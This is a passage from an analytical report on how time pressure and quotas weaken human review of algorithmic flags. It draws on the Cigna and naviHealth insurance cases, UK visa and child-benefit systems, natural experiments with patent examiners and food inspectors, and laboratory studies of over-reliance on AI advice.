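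Denials stood by default, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor had considered the records, so a longer review would not necessarily have led to approval under Cigna's reading of its own rule.

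### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

In a July press release, Cigna (2023) objected to "recent media misrepresentations", and it defends the process at greater length on its website. The company says it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost procedures, and only after treatment. It says it pays 94 per cent of those claims automatically and that the denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. A clinic can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and clinics in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also denies that its directors have any incentive to refuse claims.

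Most of these points concern how much harm a denial does, not whether anyone reviewed it. Resubmission is a fair answer when the clinic typed the wrong code, because correcting the code is quicker for everyone than a doctor's review. The 94 per cent is less relevant, since it describes claims that never needed a reviewer. If the same percentage held in early 2022, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims in two months, and paying 4.7 million of them doesn't show how much care Cigna took with the rest. Cigna maintains that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it gives no review time of its own to compare with the 1.2 seconds.

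Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because directors made the denials. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that the plans' wording does not allow an algorithm to decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He added that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

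The ruling does not establish the 1.2-second figure as fact, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that it sends a particular letter with every PxDx denial and had not sent one to these three patients, who offered no evidence to the contrary.

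In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1.2-second figure and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx is called an algorithm matters little for human review, because a doctor who signs fifty refusals at once has not examined the list or the patients.

In August 2026, the two sides in the case filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two patients remained as plaintiffs. The patients proposed to ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider class. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses, who may be able to explain how Cigna arrived at its average.

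### Four minutes for a prior authorisation

Cigna's spreadsheets also covered slower work, in which directors reviewed cases one at a time. Rucker and Armstrong report handle times of four minutes for a prior authorisation, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests. The directors were mainly checking nurses' recommendations rather than software's, but they would face the same pressure with an algorithmic flag.

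The spreadsheet gave each director a percentage score, and the reporters worked out a formula that reproduces it:

score = (cases × handle time, added up over all types of case) ÷ hours worked

The formula matched 87 per cent of the directors' scores exactly and came within one or two percentage points of all but one of the rest. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate but did not elaborate.

Under this formula, a director who spends eight minutes on every case with a four-minute handle time scores at most 50 per cent. In October 2020 Cigna told one director, Debby Day, to raise her score to at least 70 per cent or risk losing her job. If the 2022 handle times already applied, she could spend no more than 5 minutes and 43 seconds on an average prior authorisation to reach that score, and less if her hours included other duties.

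Cigna called a handle time an average, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. In practice, an average becomes something like a maximum once managers score people against it. The allowance may also shrink if slower directors speed up and the company recalculates the average.

Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee. It said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, not to evaluate directors, though managers might raise it with a director whose figures differed greatly from their peers'. Cigna's internal messages fit Day's account better than the company's. Her manager wrote in 2019 that "transaction volume", the measure behind the score, was one factor in pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies that it tied pay to denials or handle times. In emails and a recorded call, Day repeatedly asked how the company measured quality. She said she and others had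 asked how often appeals overturned directors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

She gave examples of errors that a slower reading could catch. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. A director who pasted in the nurse's wording would have confirmed the mistake. Day and another former director said colleagues called this practice "click and close". Cigna said it had never heard the term and would not tolerate the practice.

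The two sides disagree about which decision is faster. Cigna argued that a director in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical evidence, a letter and possibly a call to the patient's doctor. Day and the other director said that denying was faster because the nurse had already written the reasons. Both could be right about different files, since denying is quicker when a case arrives with a finished denial, but approving is probably quicker when it doesn't. Comparing the directors' decisions with the nurses' recommendations would show whether directors with higher scores agreed with the nurses more often.

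### naviHealth's target for agreement

Another American company, naviHealth, seems to have set a target for agreement with its software. It belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group and manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's own programme for older people. The government funds these plans, so the money involved is largely public.

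Its software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The health news outlet STAT reported, in an investigation reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, that the software forecast 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

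In 2022, three years after Walter's stay, naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the forecast, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1 per cent, according to company documents obtained by STAT and summarised by the AI Incident Database. For a forecast of 16.6 days, those margins are twelve hours and four hours. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes the 1 per cent as an "overall target" and reports that employees who did not keep to the forecasts risked dismissal.

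An overall target is looser than a target for each patient, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a case manager has ten patients with a forecast of 15 days each. An overall margin of 1 per cent allows her 1.5 extra days in total. If one patient needs ten extra days, she has to take 8.5 days from the other nine. If the 1 per cent margin applied to each patient separately, she could give that patient at most 3.6 extra hours.

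Under a speed target, an official tends to choose whichever answer is quicker, and halving the quota gives them time to check again. More time does not help when the target is agreement with the algorithm. A case manager who spends a whole day establishing that Walter cannot live alone will still miss the target if she acts on what she has found, and a second case manager would face the same problem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the reward attaches to one of the possible answers, so even an employee with unlimited time has a reason not to look for the other.

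Agreement targets also make the override rate a poor measure of the software's accuracy. A low rate might otherwise mean that the forecasts are good, but when employees must keep within 1 per cent of them, it shows only that employees met the target. If naviHealth adds the resulting stays to its database, later forecasts will be based partly on lengths of stay that earlier forecasts determined.

naviHealth has consistently denied that the software decides anything. Its spokesman told KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and is there to help plan a patient's care. That is hard to reconcile with Walter's records, in which a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days when he or she argued that Walter no longer qualified. It is also hard to see why a company would need a 1 per cent margin around a planning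 aid.

The Hospitalist reports that patients' families have sued UnitedHealth and that naviHealth told Bloomberg Law the suit has no merit. The plaintiffs claim that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials based on the forecasts are overturned, but that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Successful appeals would then cover about two denials in a thousand, so the 90 per cent figure, like the success rate of the Dutch objections, is not a general error rate. The case was still active in 2026, and Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a scheduling order from 31 March.

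### UK visa applications

From 2015, the UK's Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applicants green, amber or red, in order of rising risk, based partly on nationality. Officials still made each decision and had daily targets for the number they made. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that they spent the least time on green applications and the most on red.

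Unlike the invented housing office, this system gave people with a bad flag more of an official's time. Under a daily target, that extra time is taken from other applications. Suppose an officer has 300 productive minutes to decide 40 applications, ten of them red. If she spends 15 minutes on each red file, she has five minutes for each of the others. She then hurries mostly through applications the software favoured, and her most likely errors are granting visas she would have refused after a closer look.

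Applicants with a red rating faced a different danger, because an officer who knows that the software has rated an applicant as risky may spend the extra minutes looking for a reason to refuse. Some Dutch officials may have done this with high-scoring claims. If the department uses past refusals to judge which nationalities are risky, these refusals can then affect later ratings, a problem that smaller caseloads would not have solved.

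The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court as discriminatory. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, but it stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised to redesign the process. The challenge was about nationality, so the withdrawal left the question of daily targets largely unresolved.

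### UK child benefit in 2025

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday. The records could miss a family's return, for instance when a family from Northern Ireland flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin.

HMRC had at first compared the travel data with payroll records, a sensible check, since a parent whose British employer still pays her every month has probably not emigrated. It dropped the comparison when it expanded the scheme, officially to streamline the process. After the press reported the mistakes, HMRC apologised and brought the payroll check back.

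HMRC accepted that many of the families were still living in the UK, but the error rate depends on how one counts those that had not replied. They may have emigrated, or they may not have understood the letter. Dividing the confirmed mistakes by all 23,500 families gives the lowest possible rate, because it assumes that every family that did not reply was correctly flagged. The rate is highest if all of those families are counted as mistakes too.

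The payroll check that HMRC removed was an automated data match, so officials' workload does not explain the false flags. Still, the check had kept weak flags from reaching families and staff. Without it, the work of checking fell to parents, who had to prove that they had not moved.

### The figures compared

Cigna's four minutes is close to the two minutes in Robodebt's BOOST guide and the three to five minutes that Nevada mentioned in 2025. A person can at least open a file in that time, but not in the reported 1.2 seconds. Only the Cigna rows in the table give a time per case.

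| Organisation | Time or quota | Who measured or reported it | Form of weak review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PxDx denials | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | Company records seen by reporters; Cigna disputes the figure | Batch approval |
| Cigna, prior authorisations | 4 minutes per case | Company spreadsheet seen by reporters; Cigna calls it an average, not a limit | Hurried review |
| naviHealth | Stays within 3%, later 1%, of the forecast | Company documents obtained by STAT | Pressure to agree, whatever the time available |
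| UK Home Office, visas | Daily decision targets, with time varying by risk rating | Borders inspector | Hurried review, mainly of low-risk applications |
| HMRC, child benefit | None reported; about 23,500 families lost payments | HMRC | Removal of an automated check |

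## Natural experiments in which the time or load per case changed

An inquiry can establish that an office was short of time and made bad decisions, but it can seldom show that the lack of time caused them. In most of the agencies covered so far, something else was also wrong, such as Robodebt's unlawful formula or the strict Dutch rules on childcare benefit. Inquiries also start from a failure, so they leave out overloaded offices that decided well, and nobody knows how common those offices are.

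Comparing fast officials with slow ones doesn't settle the matter either. In the invented housing office, someone who spends two minutes on each case and confirms nearly every flag may be careless, or may simply have received the obvious cases. What one observes is a sum:

difference in decisions = effect of review time + difference in the cases and the people

In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control change the time per case for reasons unrelated to the cases, which brings the last term close to zero. Suppose the housing office assigns files at random, and an old payroll rule gives half the officials an hour per case and the other half thirty minutes. If the thirty-minute group confirms more flags, lack of time is very probably the reason, provided the rule changes nothing else about their work, which is usually the hardest condition to meet.

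### Patent examiners who lose time at each promotion

The US Patent and Trademark Office allots examiners a number of hours per application, depending on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by about 10 to 15 per cent. The office enforces the allotments through a quota of work credits, which managers check every two weeks. An examiner can spend longer on one application but has to make up the time on others.

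Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions to study how time affects decisions. The study did not involve an algorithm. Examiners search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for evidence that an invention is not new or is obvious. The law presumes that an application is sound, so an examiner who runs out of time without finding a reason to refuse has to grant the patent.

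The study covers more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within small groups of specialists, so an examiner should receive much the same mix before and after a promotion. Frakes and Wasserman followed each examiner from grade to grade with a model that, in simplified form, is

grant = examiner + year + experience + grade + chance

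The examiner term accounts for each examiner's usual leniency, and the experience term accounts for what examiners learn over the years. The grade term therefore measures how the same examiner's grant rate changes at a higher grade. The table gives the hours for one complex and one simple technology (the "AI" column covers artificial intelligence inventions) and the rise in the grant rate compared with grade GS-7.

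| Pay grade | Hours, AI | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate, experience not separated | Rise in grant rate, experience separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
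| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Halving the time per application is associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate. The office as a whole granted 68 per cent of applications. The 10-point estimate is safer, because examiners' grant rates also rise in their first few years for reasons unrelated to promotion.

Promoted examiners get less time per application, but they also have more experience and higher pay, so the study's value depends on ruling out other explanations for their higher grant rates. Experience is a poor explanation because grant rates jump at a promotion and eventually fall while the examiner stays in the new grade. After nine years at GS-14, they are over five percentage points lower than on arrival. Pay is also a poor explanation because grant rates don't rise when examiners get raises within a grade, which don't change their hours.

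Supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Examiners gain the authority to sign their own decisions in the last two steps of the table, and they could be using it to slack off. But grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stay the same. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax before the last two steps. Their best reply is that refusals based on obviousness declined most after promotions. These refusals take longer than those on other grounds because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. An examiner who had merely stopped caring would have less reason to cut back on obviousness refusals in particular.

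The evidence on examiners' searches for prior art supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In granted patents, examiners supplied about 55 per cent of the prior art cited, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share was five percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or two points lower after separating out the effect of experience. This is a crude measure of effort, as the authors say, and it excludes every application the examiner refused.

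Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra patents were bad ones by looking at 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices had approved 44 per cent of these inventions. The share was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

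The seven-point drop is an average over all the patents an examiner grants, including those that would have passed anyway, so the additional patents could be much weaker than it suggests. Suppose an examiner used to grant 60 of every 100 applications, and both foreign offices approved 48 per cent of those 60, or about 29. After the promotions she grants 70, and both foreign offices approve 41 per cent, again about 29. On these figures, hardly any of the ten extra patents would have passed abroad. The true effect could be much smaller, because the seven-point estimate has a margin of error of about four points either way, and inventors who apply on three continents are not typical. Frakes and Wasserman conclude only that the additional patents are of more doubtful quality than the average one, and leave open whether they are legally invalid.

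Using the larger set of effects in the table, they also estimate that the office would issue about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7. They estimate that savings on later lawsuits would outweigh the extra salaries. But with a fixed budget, longer examinations also mean that the office decides fewer applications and the queue grows, which is the same constraint the housing office faced.

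This is the best causal evidence that a time quota changes official decisions, but the examiners are trained specialists who still have ten hours or more per case, so it doesn't show how much worse decisions get at four minutes. The examiners lost half their time over a career, while the housing officials lost fourteen-fifteenths of theirs at once.

### Food inspectors late in the day

Food inspectors get tired and want to go home, even though they have no quota of violations to find. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel studied 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. An average inspection lasted 63 minutes and found 2.4 violations. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same business when those visits happened to fall at different points in the inspector's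 day.

Inspectors cited 3.73 per cent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. After three hours, they cited about 11 per cent fewer, or roughly one missed violation in every four inspections. The number fell by a further 5 per cent when a visit might run past the inspector's usual finishing time.

Inspectors do not seem to have produced this pattern by visiting dirty restaurants first. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) report in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, a working paper on the same data, that the 86 inspectors had little discretion over their schedules, which followed due dates and geography. If anything, they visited businesses with more violations at the previous inspection very slightly later in the day. Businesses whose inspections were at risk of an overrun had averaged 3.1 violations the previous time, compared with 2.3 for the others,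 so the inspectors were not saving easy visits for the end. The researchers also assume that inspectors cite only real violations, because each needs evidence, and that a lower count therefore means a less thorough inspection. Kitchens might still get cleaner during the day, but the inspectors they interviewed thought the opposite more likely, and the analysis adjusts for the time of day.

Inspection times help distinguish fatigue from hurry. Visits that risked making inspectors work late were about 4 per cent shorter, but inspectors found violations at their normal rate per hour, so they seem to have just left earlier. As inspectors worked more hours, their visits also became shorter, but they found fewer violations per hour, which looks more like fatigue. The risk of working late had no detectable effect on the number of critical violations found, the ones that most directly cause food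 poisoning, so inspectors in a hurry apparently dropped the less important checks first. Fatigue may have been less selective, since inspectors also found almost 3 per cent fewer critical violations with each hour worked, but that estimate is only weakly significant.

All these effects are much smaller than those for patents. They come from losing two or three minutes of an hour-long visit, and some departments could reduce them at no cost by spreading inspections more evenly over the week. Inspectors also found between 1 and 2 per cent more violations at a business for each violation they had found at the previous one, so a benefits official who has just uncovered a real fraud might well look harder at the next claimant.

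### Clinical alerts: more flags or more work

Doctors who use electronic records see something closer to an algorithmic flag. Software warns them about a drug interaction or reminds them that a patient is due for a vaccination, and they accept or dismiss the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts from January 2010 to June 2013.

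A busy clinician can save time by dismissing an alert, because accepting it usually means ordering something. The opposite was true in the housing office, where officials saved time by confirming the flag.

Ancker and colleagues separated the amount of work from the number of alerts.

| Change | Effect on the likelihood of accepting a reminder |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
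| Repeats make up five percentage points more of all reminders | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | No detectable effect |

If the relationship in the first row is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 25 per cent of them acts on 75 reminders per hundred visits. With four per visit, she accepts 17.5 per cent and acts on 70, and with five she acts on 61.

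But it may not be causal, because this was not a natural experiment. Nothing outside the clinics changed the number of alerts, and clinicians with sicker patients got more of them. Ignoring reminders may also have caused more repeats, rather than the other way round, because a doctor who dismisses a reminder to order a blood test will probably see it again at the next visit. Clinicians may also have differed in ways that weren't measured, since those who got more drug alerts per visit were, unexpectedly, almost twice as likely to accept reminders.

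Clinicians with more visits than the median accepted 21.8 per cent of reminders and the others 20.6 per cent, which is no real difference. But visits per year measure total work rather than time pressure. A part-time doctor with 700 visits may have no more time for each than a full-time colleague with 2,300. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, so their result is evidence against the idea that volume makes people ignore alerts, but it is weak evidence about the effect of minutes per case. The study could show even less about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them whatever their circumstances. It also did not check which dismissals were mistakes.

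Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital system that removed irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before. If they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 per cent.

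Evidence from Britain's National Health Service has similar limits. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes research in which hospital nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses with fewer than 10. The research relied partly on the nurses' own reports and covered a single point in time, and wards with more alerts probably differ in many other ways. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they also dismiss alerts quickly because the alerts pop up when they have opened the chart to do something else.

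### Public officials and algorithmic flags

Most good field studies of officials who use risk scores have varied the tool but not the workload. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate with or without an algorithm's support. With it, they shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. This is strong evidence that human review of a score can be worthwhile, but the trial did not test whether the benefit would last if the number of reports per worker doubled. A natural experiment arose in a county in the western United States that could display its risk score only in morning sessions, but it too compared decisions made with and without the tool.

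Research on judges is no more advanced. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. The review also reports that age, marital status, employment and race predict when judges depart from an algorithm's advice at sentencing. A judge's caseload that week may also matter, but researchers can detect its effect only if they record it.

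Call screeners at one American child-welfare office seem to respond to load. They disagree with their risk tool most often when the office is unusually quiet or unusually busy. In quiet periods they accept more low-risk cases for investigation, and in busy periods they turn away more high-risk cases. The busy-period pattern fits time pressure better than automation bias, since turning a case away is less work for the office than investigating it. But this is a correlation. Busy periods may bring different calls, and the screeners may have been saving the investigators' time rather than their own.

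As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a natural experiment in which the number of algorithmic flags per public official changed for reasons unrelated to the cases. This is the main gap in the causal evidence. The alert studies involve an algorithm but are not natural experiments like the patent study, which involved no algorithm.

An agency might be able to fill much of the gap from its own logs by using public holidays. If a data match runs every night, a week with a holiday brings the usual flags to staff who have four days instead of five, which cuts the time per flag by a fifth unless they let some wait. A change in the flagging threshold would not work because it alters the mix of cases as well as the load. The agency would compare decisions in short and ordinary weeks, leave out Christmas and other seasons when claimants' circumstances change, and have fresh reviewers re-examine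 a sample from each. If officials normally reject a fifth of flags and the short week changes that rate by two percentage points, about the size of the change at a single promotion of a patent examiner, the agency would need roughly 6,000 decisions from each kind of week to detect the difference.

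## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and reliance on automated advice

In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same cases and the same automated advice but different amounts of time, a comparison missing from the field evidence. Researchers also know which advice was wrong, which agencies seldom do.

In a typical experiment, volunteers answer a series of questions whose answers the researchers know, such as whether a hotel review is fake. A computer gives them advice that is sometimes wrong. The researchers set a tight time limit for some people or some questions and a looser one for others, then compare how often people follow the advice and how often they are right. Some experiments give people several tasks at once instead of a time limit.

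### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, not just accepting a lot of advice. If two officials each receive 100 flags, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each confirms 90, one could have confirmed 10 wrong flags and the other all 20.

| | Right flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 90 |
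| Second official | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 74 |

One official rejects only wrong flags, while another rejects one flag in ten whether it is right or wrong. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, so their manager would see no difference.

Researchers measure over-reliance in two main ways. In the first, they show people the advice at once and count how often they give the computer's answer when it is wrong. This count includes some people who would have made the same mistake unaided. In the second, they ask for an answer before showing the advice, then count how often people abandon a correct answer. This isolates the influence of the advice better but is less like the actual job, in which an official who opens a flag usually sees the computer's conclusion before forming their own.

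### When accepting advice under pressure makes sense

Research on automation bias began in aviation, long before current AI tools. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people fail to monitor automation when manual tasks compete for their attention. An official who answers the phone between files might therefore check flags less carefully, even with plenty of time for each file.

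Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied time pressure in a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and hurt it when the aid was unreliable.

The invented housing office shows why both results make sense. Suppose an official who ignores the flag and judges each file in four minutes is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the flag is right or wrong. She could instead accept every flag.

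| Right flags per 100 | What the official does | Correct decisions | People falsely charged | Overpayments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Accepts every flag | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | Judges alone | 70 | 6 | 24 |
| 20 | Accepts every flag | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | Judges alone | 70 | 24 | 6 |

If *p* is the share of flags that are right and *q* is an official's own accuracy, she will make more correct decisions by accepting every flag whenever *p* is greater than *q*. A shorter time limit lowers *q* but leaves *p* unchanged, so if the limit is short enough, even an unbiased official will make fewer mistakes by accepting the flags.

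The wrongly flagged people pay for this gain in accuracy. With 80 right flags, accepting everything produces ten more correct decisions, but the number of people falsely charged rises from 6 to 20, which is all of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If *F* is the harm of a false debt and *M* the harm of a missed overpayment, accepting every flag does less harm only when

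(1 − *p*) × *q* × *F* < *p* × (1 − *q*) × *M*

For 100 flags, this means 14*F* < 24*M*. An official who considers a false debt twice as bad as a missed overpayment should therefore not accept every flag, even though accepting them all would raise her accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent.

A good reviewer would instead treat the flag as one piece of evidence and look hardest at the files where it seemed weak. But she also has to know roughly how often the flags are right. The last two rows show what happens if she trusts a bad system. They are plausible, since Michigan later reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings its software made alone.

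### Ten seconds to a minute per decision

More recent experiments with AI advice show the same split between accuracy and over-reliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by applying logical rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. An inferior medicine earned half a point, and the researchers counted following either inferior or wrong advice as over-reliance.

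In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one countdown for the session and a 60-second countdown for each alien. The 60-second countdown turned red at zero, but participants could take longer.

| Form of help | Seconds per alien, no pressure → pressure | Score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
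| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure reduced accuracy by 15 points among people without advice, but by only three among those with it. However, when people saw the advice immediately, they accepted 59 per cent of the bad recommendations under time pressure, compared with 41 per cent without time pressure, a statistically significant rise. An agency that looked only at accuracy might miss this and conclude that its software had made hurried review safe.

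Working faster adds to the harm because people receive more bad advice in the same session. At the average speeds, someone shown the AI's advice immediately would treat about 16 aliens in an unhurried session and 29 in a hurried one. The AI gave bad advice for four aliens in ten, so that person would accept bad advice about 2.6 times in the first session and 6.9 times in the second. The hurried session would therefore produce more than two and a half times as many accepted errors for slightly less than twice the output.

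An earlier experiment by the same researchers did not find this effect. Each of its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice appeared immediately, over-reliance was 56 per cent with timers and 51 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so many of the blocks without timers were also hurried.

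Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, used shorter limits to test whether time helps people move away from an anchor, a first suggestion that pulls later judgements towards it. In their first experiment, 47 volunteers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The researchers told them that the AI advising them was 85 per cent accurate, then reversed its correct prediction for eight of the 36 students. Volunteers rejected 48 per cent of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

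This is fairly good evidence that a few more seconds can help, though each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit. The evidence also applies only to errors that people knew enough to recognise. The AI was also wrong about roughly seven of the other 28 students, but the volunteers rejected only about a tenth of its predictions for those 28, whatever the time limit.

The second experiment, with 479 people, had less encouraging results. Rastogi and colleagues gave some volunteers 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, which is a sensible way to ration a reviewer's time. These volunteers had an overall accuracy of 61.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for people who had about 18 seconds for every student and 61.9 per cent for people who worked without advice.

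The AI's mistakes on its unsure predictions show why the extra time achieved so little.

| Group | Seconds for these students | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 | 61.8% |
| Advice, same time for every student | 18 | 36.4% |
| Advice, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, and told that the AI was unsure | 25 | 43.8% |

People scored about 24 points lower when they saw the wrong advice, and giving them seven extra seconds raised their scores by only about one point. Telling them the AI was unsure helped more, which supports the earlier point about Dutch officials who did not know why the model had selected a claim.

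People can also spend extra time persuading themselves that the advice is right. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to follow wrong advice more often. This was a trend rather than a firm result, but it suggests that a long review time does not prove the review was careful.

### Whether the advice comes first

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow automated advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, tested two kinds of time limit separately in spatial reasoning and counting tasks. The first limited how long people could study the problem before giving their own answer, and its effect depended on the task. The second limited how long they could then consider the AI's suggestion. People with less time at this stage were less likely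 to follow the suggestion and tended to keep their original answer.

This result seems to contradict the experiment with the aliens, but both fit the idea that hurried people tend to default to whichever answer is already available. That is the computer's answer if they see the advice first, and their own if they have to commit to one before seeing it. Benefits officials who receive a flag nearly always see the computer's answer first.

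Agencies could ask officials for a decision before showing them the flag. Swaroop and colleagues found evidence that this helps some people more than others. Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. Under time pressure, these participants scored 55 per cent on hard problems when they saw the advice immediately and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The other participants scored about the same either way, but were faster when they saw the advice immediately. The researchers found this pattern by exploring their data afterwards, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Asking for a first answer also takes time, and it would be difficult to hide from officials in a fraud unit why they had received a file.

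Time pressure can make people worse at telling good advice from bad, even when they give their own answer before seeing the advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 volunteers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. The advice was wrong half the time. In the timed condition, people earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

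The clearest effects appeared among people who also saw a written explanation from ChatGPT. Under time pressure, they were less likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. They seem to have weighed the advice less carefully rather than simply followed it more often, since following it more often would have led them to correct more of their wrong answers. The explanations may have made the advice harder to judge, because ChatGPT had been told which label to defend and could produce arguments for either one.

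People took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit, but 20 seconds when they had a 30-second limit and a clock on the screen. A caseload quota might similarly speed officials up by more than it requires, especially if a whiteboard shows their numbers to the whole office.

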